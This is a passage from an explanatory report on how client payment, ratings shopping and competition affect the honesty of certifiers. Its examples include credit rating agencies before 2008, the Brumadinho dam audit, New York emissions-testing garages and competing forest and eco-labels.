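But a higher rating can still be accurate. Moody's ratings are only a benchmark, and S&P's may have been too low before 1974. An issuer that pays for a rating may also tell the agency more, which can justify a higher rating for some borrowers. Later defaults help show whether an agency raised its ratings to please issuers or because it had better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined defaults for the same period and found that the agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of investor-paid agencies, after the agencies began charging issuers. It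 interprets the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information.

S&P might have learned more about every issuer and still given generous ratings to those that paid the most. So the episode shows that payment can affect ratings, but investors were not necessarily worse informed after 1974.

Later evidence gives more reason to worry about issuers paying for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are complex securities built from pools of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities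 more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same payer, so an organisation may be able to improve its judgements by keeping analysts away from sales.

Investor-paid ratings may also be useful alongside issuer-paid ones. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors, began to cover the same companies. If this holds elsewhere, a buyer could discipline client-paid certifiers without replacing them, by adding a single competitor that someone else pays. Investors already pay for many ESG ratings, but those have other problems.

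### When client payment reveals more

Client payment worked very badly under Gujarat's old system. The best argument for it is that an honest certifier can tell the market more when sellers pay, as Stahl and Strausz (2017) show in *Certification and Market Transparency*.

Suppose 60 of 150 sellers can make a good product, which costs $55 to produce and is worth $100 to a buyer. The other 90 have a poor product, which costs nothing to produce and is worth $20. Only the seller knows which kind it has. Without a certifier, a buyer would pay at most the average value of $52, which does not cover the cost of the good product, so nobody makes it.

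Now suppose sellers can buy a certificate for $30. A good seller buys one, charges $100 and keeps $15 after costs. A poor seller does not, because an honest certificate would only confirm that its product is worth $20. Buyers can work this out, so they treat any product without a certificate as poor. The certifier inspects only 60 products, but buyers learn the quality of all 150.

When buyers pay for the inspection instead, they can't infer anything about a product from the lack of one, because the seller had no part in the decision. Sellers of good products ask a high price, and some sellers of poor products bluff by asking the same. If buyers inspected every expensive product, nobody would bluff and the inspections would be a waste of money, but if they never inspected, every seller of a poor product would bluff. So these sellers bluff some of the time, and buyers inspect some of the time.

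The certifier's fee determines where it settles. The formulas in Stahl and Strausz give the following averages with the numbers above, ignoring the certifier's own costs.

| | Buyers pay $15 per inspection | Buyers pay $20 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| High price that sellers ask | $80 | $60 |
| Poor sellers who ask it | 20 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Good products among those at the high price | 75% | 50% |
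| Inspections that buyers order | 60 | 80 |
| Certifier's income | $900 | $1,600 |

The higher fee encourages sellers to bluff, so buyers know less and order more inspections. Normally, a certifier that charges more sells less. The certifier earns most when a high-priced product is as likely to be poor as good, which is when buyers are least certain. Buyers who catch a seller bluffing walk away, and at a fee of $20 this prevents the sale of 40 of the 150 products.

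A certifier paid by sellers has no such reason to keep buyers uncertain. It could earn up to $2,700 by charging the 60 good sellers as much as $45 each. Stahl and Strausz conclude that certifiers will tend to choose seller payment on their own, and that regulators don't need to impose either model.

The most important assumption behind that conclusion is that the certifier tells the truth. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave bribery and capture out of the model. They point out that a poor seller would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the official fee, and that buyers might also offer bribes for a worse report, to get a lower price. In their view, rating agencies should return to investor payment only if capture is significantly worse under issuer-pays. In Gujarat, though, the auditors that plants hired were filing false reports on a large scale, and plants could buy a false report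 for less than an honest one.

The model also assumes that certification is voluntary. If the law requires every plant to have an audit, little can be inferred about a plant from the fact that it had one. Even so, about 30 per cent of the plants in the Gujarat sample filed no report in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were choosing not to file, so a regulator can treat a missing report as a reason to visit the plant.

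Stahl and Strausz cite the car industry as a real case that fits their model. In about 80 per cent of cases, the supplier of a part requests the test rather than the carmaker. But a faulty part eventually fails, and a certifier that passed it is likely to be found out. Buyers rarely get that kind of evidence about a credence attribute such as labour conditions, so the case for trusting a client-paid certifier is weaker there than for brake parts.

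Having buyers pay for inspections works better when someone subsidises them. If inspections cost buyers almost nothing, buyers can deter low-quality sellers by checking only some of the time. Society then pays for fewer inspections than if every good seller had to buy a certificate. This is an argument for consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which sells its test results to readers and receives money from the state. It once ordered products for testing directly from their makers, but began buying them from shops after it found that a maker had tampered with the test items. Independent funding had not protected the tests while makers could still choose which items were tested.

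### Fees that rise with the grade

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, credit rating agencies commonly charged more for better ratings, and regulators blamed this for inflated ratings. If an agency earns $100,000 for a top rating and nothing for a poor one, it has a direct reason to give a top rating. A flat fee, due whatever the rating, removes that reason.

But *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a flat fee can leave readers with less information, even if the certifier never lies. Suppose 50 companies have a product worth $100, another 50 have one worth $20, and any of them could sell without a certificate for $20. A certifier that can vary its fee by grade will grade every product accurately, charge $80 for the top grade and nothing for the bottom one, and earn $4,000.

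A rule then forces the certifier to charge every company the same fee. It cannot charge $40 for accurate grades, because no company would pay $40 to learn that its product is worth $20. But it can give all 100 companies the same certificate. Buyers will then pay $60, the average value, for a certified product and $20 for an uncertified one. Every company therefore pays the $40 fee, and the certifier again earns $4,000. All the products still sell, but buyers no longer get grades.

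In the model this loss of transparency does no economic harm, because each product's quality is already fixed. But certification of safety or labour conditions is partly meant to change what firms do. If safe and dangerous factories receive the same certificate, owners no longer profit from making factories safe, as in the shirt example. So a rule that requires flat fees should also specify what the certifier must report. In Gujarat, the regulations required auditors on a flat fee to report pollution readings in a standard format, so they could not merge clean and dirty plants into a single grade.

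The accuracy bonus in Gujarat also shows that fees can safely depend on an auditor's work if they reward accuracy. An auditor who correctly reported a heavily polluting plant earned more than one who wrongly passed it. A regulator can copy this only where it has a reliable second measurement, which is easier to get for smoke than for workers' freedom to join a union.

A flat fee also leaves the auditor with an incentive to please the client in order to win future work. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers would pay them up front for reviewing a deal, even if another agency was hired to rate it. An agency no longer lost its whole fee by being strict, but the issuer could still collect several reviews and hire the agency that seemed most generous. The Franken amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill included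 similar up-front payments, but Congress removed the amendment so that the financial regulator could study the matter further.

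## Ratings shopping and what the certifier must publish

Clients who pay raters up front can still shop for ratings. How much this misleads readers depends on how many raters a client tries and how much those raters disagree.

Suppose a company's true quality is 60 out of 100, and three raters score it independently. Their errors are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of their scores fall between 50 and 70. If the company hires one rater and publishes the score, it averages 60 and has a 16 per cent chance of reaching 70. If the company hires all three and publishes the highest score, it averages about 68.5 and has about a 40 per cent chance of reaching 70, because the chance that all three scores fall short is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60 per cent.

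To correct a published score, readers need to know how many ratings the company sought. On average, the right correction is to subtract 8.5 points for the best of three ratings, 5.6 for the better of two and nothing for a single rating. If readers assume that every company shops, they will be unfair to those that don't. But if they make no correction, a company with a true quality of 65 that hired one rater will look worse, on average, than the company that sought three ratings and has a true quality of 60.

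### When shopping and inflation pay

Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so the chance to shop cannot by itself explain why ratings became inflated only decades later. Skreta and Veldkamp, in a column on their 2009 research, suggest that the growing complexity of the assets triggered the inflation. Raters tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by getting extra ratings. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 instead of 10, the best of three scores would average only 61.7, which may not be worth two extra fees. If it were 20, the best score would average 76.9. A regulator should therefore expect the most shopping where quality is hardest to measure.

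Unlike the honest raters in that argument, the agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) can lie. An agency learns, with some error, whether an investment is good or bad. It then offers the issuer a rating and collects its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. Trusting investors take the rating at face value, while sophisticated ones allow for the agency's incentives. If the investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

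The agency inflates a rating when the fee is worth more than the future business it expects to lose. Suppose that 90 per cent of the investments it judges to be bad are bad, and that 20 per cent of bad investments default while good ones never do. Investors will then catch 18 per cent of inflated ratings. If being caught would lose the agency $1 million in future business, it will lie for any fee above $180,000. In a boom, when perhaps only 5 per cent of bad investments default, it will lie for any fee above $45,000.

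Such fees depend on trusting investors, because an issuer gains nothing from an inflated rating that everyone sees through. Bolton and colleagues point out that a fund manager may have reason to take ratings at face value, either because his pay barely depends on returns or because regulations let him buy only highly rated investments. A government that writes ratings into its rules may therefore make inflated ratings more profitable.

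Adding a second honest agency makes the market less efficient in this model, because it gives the issuer another chance to find a good rating. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. Requiring the issuer to buy and publish ratings from both would be even better, since the issuer could not shop and neither agency would gain by being generous.

### Shopping or catering before 2008

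Before the financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The junior tranches absorbed losses first, so the senior ones could receive AAA, the highest rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA.

Issuers could shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues cite a finding by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, that an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating. They also quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who admitted that the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

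If issuers discard bad ratings, a tranche with only one published rating is more likely to have an unpublished bad one, and should do worse than a tranche with two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that single-rated tranches were more likely to be downgraded. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping*, found that among mortgage-backed securities below AAA, single-rated tranches lost more. The initial yields on those tranches predicted their losses, so investors seem to have been at least partly aware of the problem.

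Shopping is a poor explanation for what happened to the AAA tranches, though. He and colleagues report that 93 per cent of AAA mortgage-backed securities had two or three such ratings, which agreed 97 per cent of the time. Few of these securities can therefore have had an unpublished low rating from a major agency.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering*, argue that the agencies catered to issuers by relaxing their standards to keep the business. In their sample of 2,790 collateralised debt obligations, investors accepted lower yields on AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, but these tranches defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two. If the agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely shopped for ratings, a second AAA rating should have indicated a safer tranche.

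For 716 of the deals, Griffin and colleagues could also compare the inputs to the agencies' models. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30 per cent on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57 per cent. Yet the agencies almost always awarded the same ratings, by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10 per cent larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7 per cent above its own model. When S&P's model allowed 10 per cent more, Moody's went about 3.5 per cent above its own.

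Deals with larger upward adjustments later suffered more downgrades. This suggests that the adjustments mostly did not improve the ratings, although an agency can have a good reason to adjust one, such as information that its model leaves out. Agencies may also have favoured big customers. *Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that mortgage-backed securities from large issuers, who brought the agencies the most business, later fell further in price than those from smaller issuers.

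Some of the failure was probably honest error. Benmelech and Dlugosz blame statistical models that did not allow for an economy-wide downturn, which would make many borrowers default at once. If every agency made the same error, their ratings could agree without any catering. But a shared error does not easily explain why agencies whose models gave different results published the same ratings, so catering seems to have contributed to the failure at the AAA level.

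A rule that exposes discarded ratings would have helped buyers of the lower tranches but done little for buyers of AAA tranches, because few AAA tranches had received a lower rating that was then discarded. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies also publish their assumptions, data, methods and fees, and every discretionary change they make to a model's result.

### A second opinion on a dam

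On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed more than 240 people. Its owner, the mining company Vale, held two declarations that the dam was stable, dated 13 June and 26 September 2018, according to Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine*. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company separate from TÜV Rheinland, issued both.

Vale may have gone to TÜV SÜD because another firm would not certify the dam. According to Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*, prosecutors alleged that Vale had replaced a firm reluctant to vouch for this dam with one that was willing, and had done the same elsewhere more than once. Fox News (2019) also reported refusals, but by two firms rather than one.

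TÜV SÜD's own engineers had doubts, and in May 2018 one wrote in an internal email, which Fox News quotes in translation, that "everything points that it won't pass". The concern was liquefaction, in which wet, loosely packed waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV SÜD's analysis of this danger gave the dam a safety factor of 1.09. A factor of 1 means the dam is only just strong enough to stand, so the estimated margin was 9 per cent. The water-pressure readings behind that estimate were unreliable.

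Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil dam how German firm approved Brazil dam before it burst* excerpts a BBC account in which investigators found that TÜV SÜD's analyses fell short of the official level. TÜV SÜD then changed its method and attached conditions to the certificate, such as no explosions near the site. The Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm* reports that prosecutors also alleged Vale executives had told a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign or risk losing the contract. If the prosecutors are right, Vale both shopped for an opinion and pressured the firm it had chosen.

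TÜV SÜD has replied that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. Its chief executive told Reuters in August 2019 that nobody yet knew what caused the collapse or what had happened at the site after September, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The September report had warned against operating heavy equipment. The defence has some force, but people living below the dam needed to see the warning as well as the declaration. A certifier should print on the certificate any conditions it depends on.

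An earlier refusal can change what a certificate means. Suppose half the dams that owners send for review are unsound. An engineering firm, judging independently, certifies 95 per cent of the sound dams and 30 per cent of the unsound ones.

- If owners can ask only one firm, a certified dam has a 76 per cent chance of being sound.
- If owners can quietly try a second firm after a refusal, 51 per cent of unsound dams get a certificate, and the chance falls to 66 per cent.
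- If a reader knows that one firm refused before another signed, the chance is only 18 per cent.

In the last case, the reader should trust the dam much less than if nobody had inspected it at all.

### What a certifier publishes when free to choose

A certifier may also prefer to reveal little, even when no client asks it to. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) describes a result by Lizzeri (1999) in which a monopoly certifier profits most from a certificate that gives buyers no information.

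Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers pay whatever they think a product is worth. The certifier charges one half and gives every seller who pays the same certificate. If all of them pay, a certified product is worth one half to buyers, the average quality. Buyers assume that a seller who refuses has a worthless product, so even the seller with the best product pays for the certificate. The certifier collects the whole value of the market, and buyers know no more than before.

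The certifier would earn far less from accurate certificates. At a fee of one quarter, only sellers with quality above one half would buy one, and the rest would sell uncertified for one quarter, their average quality. A seller with quality of exactly one half would keep one quarter with or without a certificate. The certifier would collect one quarter from half the sellers, an average of one eighth across all sellers, and no other single fee would bring in more.

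Lizzeri also showed that competition can restore disclosure. Suppose a rival offers accurate certificates for 0.1. A seller with a quality of 0.9 now keeps 0.8 instead of nothing, so it switches. As the best sellers leave, buyers expect lower quality from those who still hold the uninformative certificate, so more of those sellers switch too.

But this works only if certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose. Bolton and colleagues point out that credit rating agencies make no such commitment. An issuer that can see a rating before deciding whether to buy it can turn down a poor one and try a rival agency. A regulator that wants the benefits of competition should therefore set disclosure rules first.

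Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who learn their own quality only from the certifier and can then hide a bad result. Buyers can't distinguish a seller that hid a bad result from one that never took the test. This makes the test more valuable to sellers, but only while enough of them remain untested that buyers don't assume a seller with no published result failed. In this model, a monopolist certifier therefore offers a precise test at a high fee, and only some sellers buy it.

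A regulator could get more information to buyers with a less precise certificate that merges the worst results into one grade, because more sellers would then take the test and publish their results. Asseyer and Weksler note that the Energy Star efficiency label has only a few grades and covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which uses a scale of about twenty steps. These markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Merging the worst results also has a drawback where safety or pollution is at stake. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, and a certificate that merged all the bad readings would not have identified them.

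### Comparing the remedies

The results for the company with a true quality of 60 allow a rough comparison of the remedies. The last column shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reader's estimate, including both bias and chance.

| What the reader sees | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The best of three scores, taken at face value | 68.5 | 11.3 |
| The best of three scores, and a record that the company sought three | 60 | 7.5 |
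| All three scores, which the reader averages | 60 | 5.8 |
| One score, from a rater assigned at random | 60 | 10 |

When readers see only the best of three ratings, that rating is a worse guide than a single rating from a randomly chosen rater, even though the company paid for three times as much work.

Registering every engagement before the rater begins work would provide that record. If registration came later, a client could see a bad result and cancel before the engagement was recorded. Griffin and colleagues report that before the Dodd-Frank reforms, a bank could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep the rating hidden. They add that Dodd-Frank calls for public disclosure of such requests.

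A registry won't catch informal shopping. Bolton and colleagues warn that issuers and agencies may discuss a likely rating before the issuer formally asks for one. The rule should therefore treat any request for a preliminary view as an engagement, and the regulator should check raters' correspondence as well as their contracts.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, combining up-front fees with automatic publication of every rating removes both ratings inflation and ratings shopping. But they warn that an agency paid in advance, regardless of what it reports, may do as little work as possible, so someone has to enforce minimum standards for its methods.

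Publishing refusals and withdrawals is most useful for certificates that record only a pass. After the dam collapse at Brumadinho, for example, outside auditors refused to renew the stability certificates of 13 Vale dams and four dikes, and Vale announced the refusals, according to Safe to Work's *Vale fails safety certification for 17 dams and dikes*. Vale said the auditors had re-examined existing data using more conservative assumptions. People near those dams could then act on the refusals without waiting for a new certificate.

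The certifier should have to publish refusals, since the client has an incentive to delay. This duty should cover all certifiers in the market, or clients will go to those that keep refusals secret. Some refusals will be mistaken, so the certifier should give its reasons and let the client publish a reply. The same rules should apply to withdrawals.

A client cannot block an unsolicited rating, which a rater issues without being asked. In the example, an unsolicited score averaging 60 beside a published one averaging 68.5 would give readers some warning, although a single pair of scores could easily differ that much by chance. But unsolicited ratings have been extremely rare in credit markets, as Bolton and colleagues note. Somebody other than the client has to pay for them, and they depend on what an outsider can find out. An analyst can study a company's published accounts without its help,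 but an engineer needs the owner's permission to measure the water pressure inside a dam.

Random assignment, as in Gujarat, prevents companies from choosing their rater, which removes much of the rater's reason to cater to them. The Franken amendment would have had a board, instead of the issuer, choose the agency for the first rating of a structured finance product. After Congress dropped the amendment, the SEC published a study of assigned ratings in December 2012. A few months later, Griffin and colleagues observed that some people expected little reform to follow.

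Assigning raters also has weaknesses. A single assigned rater leaves readers with all of that rater's error, as the table shows, and a rater that gets work regardless of its record has less reason to do it well. Gujarat dealt with the second problem by using back-checks and paying for accuracy. If the client may buy more ratings afterwards, it can shop for ratings again, so the assigned rating should always appear beside any others the client publishes.

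## When competing certifiers and standards become lenient

When clients can choose their certifier, every certifier is under pressure to be lenient, because strict ones can lose business. Certifiers that share a standard can compete by applying it carelessly, as when a garage passes a car that should fail an emissions test. A regulator can catch this by retesting the car. Standard-setters can also compete by writing easier rules, which their certifiers may apply honestly. Repeating the inspection would then only confirm the pass, so buyers have to read the standard itself to find out how strict it is.

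### Garages that test car emissions

New York State leaves emissions tests to licensed private garages. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price, but they could still attract customers by passing their cars.

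Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The garage could then lose the owner's repair work too. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. At the usual margin of about 50 per cent, that is $1,100 in gross profit, or about 40 times the higher test fee. A garage can also earn money by failing a car and then repairing it, but the owner can take the car elsewhere for the retest. An owner whose car still has the problem after $450 of repairs can get a one-year exemption.

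Bennett and colleagues measured local competition by counting the rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each garage. The average was 1.6. After they adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year, each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 7 per cent of all cars failed, that is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a rival that close.

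Several details suggest that cars near clusters of garages passed more often because of leniency rather than because they were in better condition. Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. Among ordinary garages, competition made a difference only for cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes. It made almost no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

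New garages responded most strongly to competition. An extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at garages in their first year of testing and by 0.07 points at older ones. About three-quarters of the new garages stopped testing within two years, so they had good reason to want customers quickly.

Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. Competition also seems to explain only a small part of the leniency. They cite earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which estimated that garages passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. A state that gave every garage a local monopoly would probably still have to check the garages' tests.

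### A third credit rating agency

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of US corporate bonds, and politicians and regulators repeatedly called for more competition. Competition increased when Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded under new management. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings explained less of the difference in yields between bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies if Fitch's share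 was low, but only 2.2 times as likely if it was high.

Ratings shopping cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95 per cent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Issuers were therefore not replacing an unwelcome rating with one from Fitch. Becker and Milbourn also found that company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that default was not harder to predict there. One explanation they offer is that competition cut the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less to lose by pleasing issuers.

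Other researchers dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used different controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Competition from Egan-Jones, which charges investors, also seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Regulators who want to add a competitor should therefore consider who will pay it.

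### Choosing a friendlier certifier

Clients can also choose between certifiers that openly apply different standards. For example, a technology company that wants others to adopt its design can often choose among several standard-setting organisations. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a tough certifier is less likely to endorse the design, but its endorsement persuades more users.

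Suppose users will adopt a design only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being sound, and neither they nor the companies can tell which designs are sound. If 60 out of 100 designs in a field are sound, a certifier could endorse all 60 along with 20 of the 40 unsound ones, and users would still trust it because 60 of the 80 endorsed designs are sound. If only 30 out of 100 are sound, a certifier could endorse those 30 and at most 10 of the 70 unsound ones before users stopped trusting it. Companies in the first field can therefore use a much more lenient certifier without losing users' trust.

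A lenient certifier therefore does not always have low-quality clients. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) studied standard-setting organisations and found that those friendlier to the companies proposing technology tended to have higher-quality standards, as the model predicts.

However, users in the model know how lenient each certifier is. If they could not tell certifiers apart, a tough certifier's endorsement would be no more persuasive than a lenient one's, and companies would have no reason to risk a refusal. They would all go to the certifier that endorses everything, and its endorsement would carry no information.

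### An industry label beside a strict one

*Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) shows that rival labels can do harm even if buyers understand them perfectly. In the model, an environmental group sets its label's standard to achieve the greatest total improvement across all firms, while a trade association sets its own to maximise the industry's profits. Firms face different costs of improving, and each takes whichever label is most profitable for it, or none.

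One of their numerical examples gives the results below. Total improvement is the standard multiplied by the number of firms that meet it.

| Labels on offer | Standard | Firms certified, out of 100 | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's label alone | 9.0 | 15.6 | 140 |
| Industry label alone | 2.2 | 43.2 | 93 |
| Both: environmental group's label | 9.0 | 8.4 | 76 |
| Both: industry label | 1.5 | 42.3 | 65 |

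When the industry label joins the strict one, nearly half the firms that held the strict label switch to the easier one. The trade association also sets a lower standard than it would alone, because the firms that can improve most cheaply now hold the strict label, and the higher-cost firms it caters to prefer an easier standard. The two labels together certify about half of all firms, but total improvement is the same as under the strict label alone, which certified about 16%. But if the industry label came first, adding the strict one would raise total improvement by half.

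With other assumptions about costs, the industry label tends to help when most firms would find a strict standard expensive, because it draws in firms that would otherwise do nothing. If most firms could meet a strict standard cheaply, the label mainly draws them away from it and tends to do harm. Fischer and Lyon suggest that an industry may move from the first situation to the second as cleaner methods spread. A regulator might therefore welcome an easy label at first and try to merge it with a stricter one later.

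### Two labels for forests

Forest certification is a real example. After governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. A year later the American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. Environmental groups were furious, and in 2005 some took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* likening SFI to a fox guarding a henhouse. According to figures that Fischer and Lyon cite, FSC had certified 143 million hectares worldwide by about 2012, while SFI and its allied labels had certified 232 million.

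Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020), in *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, found that both American programmes, FSC and SFI, became more prescriptive over time, but FSC more so, which widened the gap between them. The requirements FSC added were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may even have benefited firms.

This counts against the simple prediction that rival standards race each other to the bottom. It does not refute Fischer and Lyon, because they compare an industry's label with the one it would have chosen without a rival, not with its label ten years earlier. It also does not show that the rivalry was good for forests, since more rules do not necessarily protect more trees. Judge-Lord and colleagues argue that people who disagreed about whether these standards were rising or falling often meant different things by "strict".

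### Where pressure for strictness comes from

Competing sellers can do better when certificates are inaccurate, even though good sellers might seem to have the most to gain from accurate ones. Shapiro and Vu (2025) found this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*. Participants played two sellers, each of whom knew only the quality of their own product. They could buy a certificate, decide whether to show it, and then set a price. The certificate always gave the true quality in some sessions, but sometimes gave a random figure in others.

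Sellers earned more with the inaccurate certificates. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100, and much larger when it ranged only from 80 to 100, where similar products made competition more intense. If two products are both worth $90 and accurate certificates reveal this, buyers have no reason to prefer either, and the sellers undercut each other. But if errors lead buyers to value one product at $92 and the other at $88 instead, the seller of the first can charge up to $4 more than the other and still make the sale.

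The errors in this experiment were random rather than lenient, and sellers competed but certifiers did not. The theory behind it predicts that accurate certificates earn sellers more if buyers care only about a product's expected value, and less only if buyers particularly dislike being disappointed. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that sellers in a crowded market will pay for a more accurate certifier.

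Buyers are a more promising source of pressure if they can tell labels apart. Fischer and Lyon describe an earlier model in which adding a second label always improves environmental protection if buyers know which label is stricter, and reduces it if they do not. Few shoppers will read two forestry standards, but they may be able to judge a label by its sponsor. LSE Business Review (2018) describes a study of 352 eco-labels in which the type of sponsor, such as a trade association or a government, was a useful indicator of how strong a label's rules were.

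A demanding buyer can also make strictness profitable. If users in the example of the 60 sound designs insisted on a 90 per cent chance of soundness instead of 75, the certifier could endorse only 6 unsound designs rather than 20. A large retailer can have the same effect by accepting only one named label from its suppliers, so that they cannot choose the standard themselves. If certifiers have to commit in advance to what they disclose, competition can push them to reveal more, as in Lizzeri's model.

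Some practitioners defend easier labels because more firms can meet them. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels* argues that labels from nonprofit groups may set stricter standards but do not always have the greatest impact. This is consistent with Fischer and Lyon's model when most firms would otherwise do nothing, so anyone defending a label this way should show whether its new clients would have done nothing without it.

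### What the European rules require

A legal minimum can stop competition from driving standards below a certain level. The European Union's Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, partly does this by barring companies from printing a symbol of their own design, such as a green leaf, on their packaging and calling it a sustainability label.

But the directive's four conditions for a certification scheme concern how its owner runs it. They do not say how clean a factory must be or how much forest a logger must leave standing. A trade association could meet all four with a standard that most of its members already satisfy. Shoppers may trust such a label more because they know the law has removed the worst labels. The conditions also do not stop a client that fails an inspection from trying another certifier.

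The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in March 2023, would have gone further. It would have required an independent verifier to check a company's environmental claims before the company could use them. A new private label would have needed official approval, and its owner would have had to show that it offered something existing labels didn't, such as greater environmental ambition. This would have made it harder to launch a lenient rival to a strict label. But the directive stalled in June 2025, when the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal and negotiators cancelled a planned round of talks. Buyers therefore can't rely on European law to keep out lenient standards.

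### Signs of leniency

Rising pass rates can be a sign of leniency, although clients may have improved. If the rates rose mainly at certifiers with new rivals nearby, as in New York, competition is a likelier cause than better conduct. Pass rates should also normally fall at first when a standard becomes stricter. But Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Their owners are unlikely to have repaired them all in time.

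A regulator can also track what clients do after a refusal. Suppose a certifier refuses 10 of its 100 clients, and 8 of the 10 get a certificate from a competitor within six months, while only 5 of the 90 that passed change certifiers. Clients are then probably leaving to find an easier pass, though some of the 8 may have fixed their problems first, and the original certifier may have been wrong about others. If the regulator can do only a few repeat inspections, these 8 clients are a good place to start because two certifiers have disagreed about them.

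Leniency shows up in revisions to a standard, especially those made after its owner loses large clients or a rival label launches. Fischer and Lyon give the example of LEED, a green building standard that restricts the use of certain plastics and forest products. A coalition of industry groups attacked it and promoted a weaker standard, Green Globes. If LEED's owner had then dropped those restrictions, a buyer would have had reason to suspect it was trying to keep clients. To spot such a change, a buyer needs dated copies of the old and new versions. She should compare the requirements that cost clients money rather than count all the requirements, because a standard can add 20 rules about paperwork and still become easier to meet if it drops a single expensive limit on pollution.

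## How auditors are captured, and when reputation prevents it

Critics charge that client payment and competition make certifiers lenient. Certifiers can reasonably answer that their business depends on trust, so a certifier that lies risks losing far more than it gains. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice-president of Moody's: "what's driving us is primarily the issue of preserving ...".

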